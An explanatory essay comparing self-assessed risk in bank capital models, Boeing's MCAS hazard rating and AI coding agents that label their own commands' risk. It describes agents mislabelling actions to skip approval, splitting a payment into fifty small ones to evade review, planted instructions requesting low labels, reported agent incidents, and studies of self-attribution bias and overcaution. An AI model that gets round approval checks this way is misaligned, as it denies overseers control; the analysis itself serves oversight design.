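A provider that claims the AI Act's exemption argues that its product fits one of four descriptions. Large banks and aircraft manufacturers influence their own requirements more directly, because they estimate how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do. A bank that expects few borrowers to default can fund its loans with less shareholder money, and a manufacturer that rates a malfunction as mild can use a simpler design. Economists and accident investigators have compared some of these estimates with what happened.

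### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, writes international standards for how much capital banks need, and each country then turns them into law.

The first of these standards, in 1988, gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and banks had to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount, or €8 for a €100 loan. The weight was the same for a stable company and a struggling one, so a bank could charge the struggling one more interest without holding more capital.

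The second standard, Basel II, took effect in 2007 and let banks choose the internal ratings-based approach. Under this approach, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by regulators converts the estimate into a risk weight. An unsecured €100 loan to a company with a 0.38% chance of default has a weight of about 65%, so the bank needs about €5.20 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is about 76% and the capital about €6.10. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a bank saves more capital by lowering a low estimate than by lowering a high one by the same amount.

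Supervisors had to approve each bank risk model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

### What German loan records show

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45, mostly large, adopted the internal ratings-based approach. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital required for some of a bank's loans could depend on its own estimates while its other loans had fixed risk weights. The bank reported default estimates for both groups.

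Between 2008 and 2012, the banks underestimated default risk only for loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. They estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for these loans, and 2.6% defaulted. For loans with fixed risk weights, they estimated 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted.

Differences between the borrowers in the two groups might explain this, so the researchers also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan from different banks. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. These estimates are comparable because the probability refers to the company, not to the terms of a particular loan.

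The researchers then sorted the loans under the internal ratings-based approach into four equal groups by the bank's estimate of default risk. The table shows how much capital an unsecured €100 loan in each group required, and how much it would have required if the bank had used the group's actual default rate.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital using the estimate | Capital using the actual rate |
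|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The supposedly safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of that. The estimates were too low in every year, during the recovery as well as the recession.

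Banks with less capital to spare had a stronger incentive to underestimate risk, and they gave the same company lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues cite three studies that confirm their results in other settings. One of these, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, covers trading, where a bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only about one day in 100. Banks' losses exceeded their own figures more often after their capital had fallen, when a low estimate helps them most.

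### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and its total cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. In the German sample, the average risk weight was 49% under the models and about 62% for the loans with fixed weights. The ratio is roughly 80%, so a bank with the same ratio across its whole business would have stayed above the floor while underestimating its defaults. The floor matters more for a bank with many supposedly very safe loans, where the models cut capital the most.

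The committee also raised the minimum default probability a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. This would have corrected little in the safest German group, where the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%.

In the EU, the output floor started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority set the floor to start on January 1, 2027 and reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

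American regulators have instead proposed abandoning many of the models. A 2023 proposal would have ended internal models for credit risk and applied a 72.5% floor where models were still allowed, mainly in trading. In March 2026 the regulators replaced it with a proposal that would also end internal models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). But Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes how the new proposal would drop the requirement to calculate risk-weighted assets in several parallel ways. The public could comment until June 18, and the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

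### Rating a hazard on an aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers list how each function could fail and put each failure in one of four main categories, based on how bad the consequences would be. The category determines how unlikely the failure must be. The figures below are the usual limits on the average probability per flight hour.

| Category | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability |
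|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Noticeably reduced control or safety margins, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The category also determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse the failure. A minor failure needs no numerical analysis, while no single fault may cause a catastrophic one. Boeing's rating of one function on the 737 MAX therefore affected both the design and the evidence Boeing had to produce.

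The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure that angle.

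Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It rated one MCAS failure as hazardous, which ordinarily means a limit of once in 10 million hours. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, Boeing met this limit partly by counting a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions. This allowed the system itself to fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is more often than is ordinarily allowed for a major failure. The reviewers said that Boeing's method was not the industry's standard approach.

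### MCAS grew and its rating stayed the same

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, where a small movement of the stabiliser has a large effect. Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from about 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its written safety analysis after this change. The analysis covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds required no new analysis.

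However, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigation agency, notes that Boeing did reassess the revised function, with pilots in a motion simulator, and kept the "major" rating. Boeing's tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not reproduce the sensor fault that might trigger it. A real fault would also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

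Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it at once. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser just over one degree in those four seconds. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each before the next.

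On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157. The first activation lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and about nine on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' responses.

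### Boeing's employees as the FAA's reviewers

Boeing rated the hazard and also did much of the reviewing. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people at the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff but then delegated those too, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

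About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, with two technical employees for each Boeing aircraft programme. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They thought delegation could be safe with enough FAA involvement, but believed that more involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

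The FAA's attention depended partly on what Boeing told it. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, since a military tanker already used a version of it. They described it across several documents, many of which were revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. People who could disagree may therefore never see a change that the manufacturer regards as minor.

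The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules, and the staff took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules needed repair.

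The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises companies that interfere with them. Manufacturers still make the first hazard rating, but the FAA should now know about a system like MCAS whatever rating they give it.

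### Intent, bias and outdated ratings

A party may put its case in too low a tier because it wants to deceive the reviewer, because it is biased towards a convenient answer, or because it has changed the design without properly reassessing the risk. Penalties and audits work best against deception, while a company that forgot to update a rating may correct it as soon as somebody asks.

The best evidence that the German banks knew about the risk is the interest they charged. Loans under the internal ratings-based approach averaged 8.8% interest, compared with 7.9% for other loans, and their rates were higher even among loans to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have priced in a risk that their reported estimates left out. Supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not make this comparison.

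Behn and colleagues nevertheless do not allege fraud, because there are more innocent explanations. Suppose ten banks estimate a company's chance of default, and the most optimistic one offers it the cheapest loan. That bank gets the business, and only its estimate enters the register. The recorded estimates would then be too low on average even if all ten banks were honest. The researchers think this may have happened too, but that the interest rates suggest the banks had some awareness that their estimates were too low.

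Outdated estimates explain less of the German result. Banks rarely revised an estimate unless they made a new loan to the company, but they underestimated defaults more on new loans. For loans issued in the year after the reform, they underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans issued in the year before it. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach, and a sudden drop would have attracted the supervisors' attention.

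MCAS is the clearer example of an outdated rating, since the written analysis described a weaker system than the one the FAA certified. Bias may also have played a part, because the "major" rating was convenient for Boeing and assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. But that assumption came from FAA guidance, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance's reaction times. The investigators therefore had reason to criticise the FAA's standard as well as Boeing's use of it.

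In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. They had misled the group that decided how much training pilots needed, not the engineers who assessed the hazard. A jury later acquitted one of the two. Neither the settlement nor the NTSB's report shows that anyone at Boeing chose the "major" rating while believing it was wrong.

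These causes also differ in how easily a reviewer can identify them. An outdated rating is the easiest to find, because the reviewer can compare the design in the safety analysis with the one on sale. Deliberate and unconscious bias are as hard to tell apart here as in tax audits, unless the reviewer has a separate record of what the party believed, such as the price a bank charged for the risk.

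### The case for letting the expert estimate

As with self-classification, the main argument for self-estimation is the reviewed party's knowledge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry to draw on its expertise. It also credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in a safety record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. That record is good evidence for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how accurate individual hazard ratings are, because most aircraft have backup systems and trained crews that can prevent a wrong rating from causing a crash.

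The German data only partly support the argument about expertise. When a loan's capital requirement depended on the bank's models, those models were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A model can rank 100 companies almost perfectly from safest to riskiest and still estimate each company's chance of default at half its true value.

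Supporters also argue that an estimate can reflect differences that a crude rule ignores. The 1988 standard, for example, treated every company loan alike and so rewarded banks for choosing the riskier ones. After the reform, the large banks lent more to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped. But these were also the companies whose risk the banks underestimated most, so some of the shift may have been towards borrowers who were riskier than they looked.

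Supervisors could build the detailed models instead of banks, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to the supervisors' models too. They found that the gap between risk weights and losses was wider under the version of the approach that let banks estimate more inputs, though this comparison rests mainly on averages. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), stresses the advantages of simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of a bank's total exposures regardless of their risk. Such a rule is hard to game by understating risk, but used alone it would bring back the incentive to make risky loans.

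Banking at least produces enough defaults to show when an estimate is wrong. A supervisor with records of 10,000 loans can check whether a predicted 1% default rate led to about 100 defaults or 200. Neither an aircraft manufacturer nor the FAA can test a claimed rate of one failure in 10 million flight hours before the aircraft enters service. Instead, engineers who understand the system and have time to study it must question the assumptions behind the figure.

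The FAA made its own estimate for MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. FlightGlobal reported that the agency finished the analysis on December 3, 2018, five weeks after the accident, and concluded that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. By then the FAA had told airlines to revise the instructions for pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

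## AI agents that label the risk of their own actions

Some AI agents rate the risk of each of their own commands just before it runs, and software immediately acts on the rating. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, had time to test and discuss their hazard rating, and investigators could later ask them what they had assumed.

### One word in a tool call

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a risk analyser that developers can turn on. OpenHands' *Security* documentation explains that the analyser adds a required `security_risk` field to every tool that can change something. The model fills in this field each time it uses the tool, and the label determines whether the user has to approve the call.

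| Level | Examples in the documentation | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading files, listing a directory, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Editing or creating files, API calls | Runs |
| HIGH | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for the user |
| UNKNOWN | Complex or ambiguous commands | Waits for the user |

Suppose a user asks the agent to free space on a company server. The agent finds a large folder of reports exported in 2024 and decides to delete it. The model writes a single tool call containing the command, `rm -r /srv/exports/2024`, and a risk label. The software extracts the label and stores it with the record of the proposed action. The analyser then returns the stored label unchanged, and the confirmation policy compares it with the threshold, which is HIGH by default.

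If the model wrote HIGH, the agent pauses and the user can read the command before it runs. If the model wrote MEDIUM, perhaps because it assumed the reports could be exported again, the agent deletes the folder before the user knows. The documentation lists file deletion under HIGH, but no step compares the command with that list. OpenHands puts its risk guidelines in the model's instructions, and a company can write its own, but the model still has to apply them.

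No second model checks the label. The documentation presents this as an advantage because it needs no extra model call and adds no delay. The OpenHands developer guide says in one place that the analyser uses a separate model, but it also describes the model labelling actions as it generates them, which matches the process above.

The guide also warns that the model "can be manipulated" and that attackers can encode a dangerous command so that the model doesn't recognise it. It offers optional analysers that compare commands with fixed patterns. If a pattern rates a command HIGH and the model rates it LOW, the final rating is HIGH. The model's label alone determines the rating only when the developer hasn't added an analyser.

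### Cline and Codex

According to the documentation for Cline, another coding agent, the model marks each command with a yes-or-no flag called `requires_approval`, and there is no fixed list of permitted commands. The model commonly treats running tests and listing files as safe. It commonly requires approval for installing a package, deleting files and moving them, since a move can overwrite something. The documentation calls these "examples, not guarantees".

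The flag's effect depends on the user's settings. When automatic approval of commands is off, as Cline recommends until the user has a specific reason to turn it on, the user approves every command. If the user allows only "safe" commands, those the model has marked as safe run without the user's approval. If the user allows all commands or turns on "YOLO mode", everything runs regardless of the flag. The model therefore decides which commands need approval only under the second setting. Cline's guide for developers who build their own agents with its toolkit shows that they can also set automatic approval for each tool.

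OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves a similar decision to the model but limits the effect of a mistake. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files a program can change and whether it can use the internet. *Add OnRequest approval_policy (#1865)*, the code change that introduced the "on-request" policy, describes the idea as telling the model about the sandbox and letting it decide when to leave. To run a command outside the sandbox, the model sets a flag and writes a one-sentence justification, and the user approves or refuses. Without the flag, the command runs inside the sandbox and the user sees no prompt.

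On-request approval is now Codex's default for interactive use. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, while an operating-system sandbox blocks internet access and changes elsewhere. If the model tries to upload a file without asking when it should have asked, the upload will usually fail. In OpenHands, the same mistake could let the upload go ahead. The sandbox protects the project folder much less, and the agent can delete a day's unsaved changes there without permission.

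OpenAI has also removed two alternatives that relied less on the model's judgement. Under "on-failure", Codex asked the user whenever a command failed in the sandbox. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026) records that OpenAI removed this policy in June. Under "untrusted", Codex ran only known-safe commands without asking. OpenAI retired that policy in August, as Crosley explains in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026). Users can now choose on-request, turn off prompts, or allow only certain kinds of prompt. They can also write rules that force a prompt before particular commands run outside the sandbox.

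### When a tool describes itself

Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools. The program that offers the tools, called a server, can attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to each one. The server's developer writes these hints, so the reviewed party here is the tool's supplier.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July version of the specification, requires applications to treat hints about a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The specification's defaults treat a tool without hints as able to make destructive changes and contact the outside world. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can label a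 tool read-only and still delete the user's files. They add that most applications in practice treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it.

Codex treats favourable and unfavourable hints differently. It always asks the user before running a tool whose own hints mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. Tax auditors follow the same logic when they concentrate on returns that report a low income.

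An agent's label arguably deserves more trust than a server's hint, because the user chose the agent's developer, while the server may belong to a stranger. That choice is a reason to expect good faith, but it is little evidence that the label is accurate. The reason to expect good faith also weakens once the agent reads a stranger's web page or email, because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those that someone else has hidden in the text.

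### Why the labels might drift low

There is reason to expect these labels to be too low. A high label delays an action and sometimes gets it refused, training favours agents that finish their tasks, and developers rarely check the labels against the actual risk. Training would therefore gradually favour low labels, even if nobody intended it.

High-risk labels cause delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of Codex with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed to leave the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of those 720. Refusals are less common than delays. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

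In the earlier formula, the party that chose the label also bore the cost of review, c. With an AI agent, the model chooses the label, but the user waits for the review. The model has no deadline or budget, and may have no stake in whether the user approves any one command. So c can affect the label only if it influences the model some other way, most likely through training.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". They give this as a reason to have a separate agent make the approval decision, but they do not measure whether the pressure lowers the main agent's risk labels. The effect would depend on what happens to approval requests during training.

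Suppose a risky command leads to a finished task 80% of the time, and simulated users in training approve 93% of the commands marked high. If a refusal ends the attempt, the model finishes 74.4% of tasks when it marks the command high and 80% when it marks it low. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in successful attempts, would then favour the low label by 5.6 percentage points. If the model found another, equally reliable route after half of the refusals, the difference would shrink to 2.8 points. If the simulated users approved everything, the difference would disappear.

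Developers can also correct the pressure towards low labels, if they look for it. OpenAI trains its model to obey policy, and a developer could build 1,000 tasks with commands of known risk and reward the model for labelling them correctly. The label is one word from a short list, so it is much easier to score than the quality of a program.

The lack of a check against the actual risk may matter more than the model's incentives. A user who has to approve a harmless command notices the interruption and may complain, but a user whose agent labels a dangerous command low-risk sees nothing unless the command causes visible damage. A developer who adjusts the agent in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about labels that were too high, and will make the agent give lower ones. This could happen even if the model has no stake in approval and the developer wants accurate labels. OpenHands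 records its security decisions in each session's history, so a developer could check a sample of the low labels.

Developers also have good reasons to reduce prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by them switch to a mode with no restrictions, or write rules so broad that they remove most of the protection. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. An agent that marks too many commands high-risk can therefore get less supervision than one that marks fewer.

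Agents can also be too cautious. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of programming tasks whose two versions differ in a single piece of evidence about a risk. For example, one version might establish that the user had accepted the risk of a deletion, making a backup or another request for confirmation unnecessary. The researchers ran eight models through 9,600 attempts in Claude Code and Codex. In 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and product, the agents took precautions despite evidence that they were unnecessary. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at judging when precautions were needed.

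These results count against the idea that training always makes agents careless, but they concern extra work more than risk labels. An agent can add a needless backup and still finish the task, while a request for approval may stop the task. The twenty developers in the study also rated work with unnecessary precautions 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale, so customer feedback may push agents towards less caution. The argument gives a reason to suspect that agents label their risks too low, but not enough to assume it of any particular model.

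### What could act as a penalty

A developer can penalise a model for a false label by deducting points in training. If a finished task earns 1 point, a false low label in the example above gains the model an average of 0.056 points. If the developer checks 5% of the labels and always recognises a false one, the deduction must be at least 1.12 points to cancel that gain. This deduction is larger than the point the model earns by finishing the task. If the developer checks every label, 0.056 points is enough.

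A developer can check every label in training far more easily than a tax office can check every return, because the developer can build the tasks and know in advance which commands are dangerous. A large deduction for false low labels alone would teach the model to mark every doubtful command as high risk, so the developer has to deduct points for false high labels too. What the model learns may also fail to carry over to real work, where commands are more varied and their risk is less obvious than in training.

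Some products stop an agent during use if its commands are refused repeatedly. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier, rather than the agent, decides which commands to block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Anthropic stops the model and hands over to the user, or ends the session if no user is available. OpenAI also stops Codex after repeated refusals by its automatic reviewer. This limits the damage that a persistent agent can do, but only refused commands count, so it doesn't stop an agent that gets a dangerous command past review with a false label. Stopping a session also doesn't change how the model behaves in the next one, unless the developer uses the record for training.

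### Sincere mistakes and false labels

Whether a penalty helps depends on why the label is wrong. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted in a file or web page, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its own goal. The list is meant to explain actions, but each reason also suggests how the agent would fill in a risk field.

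| Reason | Example | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | After a login error, the agent searches the computer for other credentials | Usually sincere but too low; false if the model recognises the risk and wants to avoid a prompt |
| Honest mistake | The agent takes a shared database for a test copy | Sincere but wrong |
| Planted instructions | A web page tells the agent to send a password file to a stranger | False if the page dictates the label; sincere but wrong if the page persuades the model that the upload is routine |
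| Misaligned model | The agent hides an action that serves its own goal | Deliberately false |

Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted a code project's remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. It also wrote that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice at the time, though it tests every release for them. Nobody knows how the agents would have labelled these actions, but an agent that treats a step as ordinary problem-solving has little reason to label it high-risk.

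Self-classification handles honest mistakes poorly because one false belief can produce both the action and the label. An agent that thinks a database is a test copy will be willing to erase it and will also label the command LOW. If it knew the database was live, it probably wouldn't propose the command. The label is therefore most reliable when the agent already understands the danger, for example when a user has explicitly asked it to delete something important. Penalties help little here, except perhaps by making the agent check which database it is using before it writes the label. A list of live databases would help more, provided the agent can't edit the list.

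An attacker can cause a similar problem deliberately by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. The attacker wants the action to go unnoticed, so the hidden text can also ask for a low risk label. The label is needed only if the model obeys the first instruction, and a model that does may obey the second too. Good training can make models harder to deceive in this way, but the label adds little protection once the deception has worked.

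Only the misaligned model resembles the party in the economists' formula, which lies when it expects to gain from lying. Deducting reward for false labels in training might make such a model honest, or might teach it to lie only where it expects no check. Randomly auditing real labels helps because the model can't know which ones someone will check.

### Fifty true labels

A dangerous plan can get through even when the agent labels every action honestly and accurately. Suppose a company adds a rule to the agent's risk guidelines that payments of $10,000 or more are HIGH and smaller ones are LOW. The agent has to pay a supplier $50,000. If it makes one transfer, it labels the payment HIGH and someone in the finance department sees the request. If it makes fifty payments of $1,000 instead, it correctly labels each one LOW and nobody sees them.

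An auditor who checked all fifty labels would find no errors, and the agent's false-negative rate per call would be zero. Yet $50,000 would have left the company without the review its rule was meant to guarantee. Penalties for false labels and training the agent to be honest would not prevent this, because every label is accurate.

The agent might split the payment for an innocent reason, such as a $1,000 limit per transfer in the payment tool or an invoice that lists fifty deliveries. It might also discover the method after someone refuses the full transfer. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Anthropic instructs the model to find a safer path and not to route around the block, but an agent could easily mistake fifty small payments for the safer path.

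The company could apply the limit to the running total instead. If a rule adds up all payments to one supplier in a day, the tenth payment of $1,000 brings the total to $10,000 and needs approval, but the agent has already paid $9,000. An agent that makes five $1,000 payments a day for ten days stays below the daily limit, so the company also has to choose a longer period or set a limit for each invoice. The Agent-First Tool API described earlier raises the risk level when an agent creates 50 support tickets in one batch, but such a rule also has to cover 50 separate calls.

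The company could instead ask the agent to label its whole plan. Under the company's rule, a plan to pay $50,000 would be HIGH no matter how many transfers it involved. But agents often decide each step only after seeing the result of the last, so the agent may not have a complete plan when it makes the first payment. The company would also depend on the agent to describe the plan fully, and an incomplete description is harder to catch than a wrong amount.

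Money is an easy case because someone can add up the payments. Other risks come from combining different actions. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent might search the user's email, read a web page and send a request to an outside site. Each action could deserve a low label on its own, but if the web page contains planted instructions, the agent can end up sending the user's private messages to an attacker. The right label for an email search therefore depends on what the agent has already read and what other tools it can use.

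## How accurate AI models are about the risk of their own actions

An agent can label a dangerous command low-risk because it judges its own work too leniently or because it doesn't know what the command will do. Researchers have measured both problems, but most of them asked models to rate actions in experiments and did not check the labels that agents such as OpenHands write during real work.

### One action, two ratings

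*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measures how lenient models are toward their own actions by changing only whose action it appears to be. It tests 10 models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families, the newest of which date from August 2025. In the baseline version, the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it out of 10. In the second version, the action appears in the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model writes the action and the rating in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the action more favourably in the second or third version than in the baseline.

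In one experiment, the models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) to fix real software faults, then rated how correct the patches were. Automatic tests for each fault showed which patches worked. The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate working patches from broken ones give 1.

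The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote the patch and the rating together. Out of 100 pairs of one broken and one working patch, the model would wrongly rank the broken patch ahead of the working one about 1, 8 and 11 times, respectively.

AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings most for their worst work. GPT-5, for example, raised its ratings of its own broken patches more than those of its working ones. Adding one point to the rating of everything they wrote would not have changed AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

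The bias also affected judgements about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of program files, and kept the cases in which the model followed them. They then asked the model whether to approve the code. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve a patch that appeared to be its own.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they happened five to ten times as often as reversals from low to high.

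Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model that it was the author also made little difference. In a new conversation, the average rating for a patch typically varied by less than half a point, regardless of whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually written it. An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models can be lenient even about actions they did not choose. After the researchers forced a model to click a phishing link, it rated the click 20% less risky than when it judged the same click in isolation.

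Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test a model's judgement on a stored set of actions by people or other models. On patches by another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as the rater's own. A developer who relied on that test would expect the model to misrank about 1 pair of patches in 100, but it would misrank about 10 in 100 when rating its own.

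Khullar and colleagues do not know what causes the bias, but they think it very unlikely that the models were lying to protect themselves. If they are right, a penalty for lying would not remove the bias.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

An earlier experiment found a larger gap between what models know about risk and what they do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents in a simulated environment and collected 328 runs in which an agent did something risky. In one run, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. The researchers turned each run into three tests.

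| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description of the situation and action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the detailed record of the run is risky | 78.2% |
| Execution | Continue the run safely from just before the risky step | 13.3% |

These results are mostly of historical interest, since the models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and others from that period. The stronger models did not have clearly smaller gaps.

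The design also exaggerates the contrast. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The execution test was much harder to pass because the model needed the highest of four safety scores. That test also used only situations in which an agent had already failed. In the original 934 runs, before this selection, an automatic evaluator had flagged 524 (56%) as risky.

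The researchers then added a verifier, a separate use of the same model that criticised each proposed action before it ran. Before the verifier's check, another step summarised the detailed record in a short description like those in the knowledge test, because the models recognised risks better in that form. If the verifier objected, the agent proposed a different action.

Across the eight models in this part of the experiment, agents with no safety instructions passed the execution test 14% of the time on average. They passed 45% of the time with safety instructions and 69% with the verifier. Tang and colleagues describe the rise from 14% to 69% as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but 55.3 is the difference in percentage points. Failures fell from 86% of cases to 31%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

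The same model was therefore much better at stopping risky actions as a critic than at avoiding them as an agent. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge actions more accurately as outside reviewers, though some of the improvement may come from the agent's extra attempts.

### Newer models

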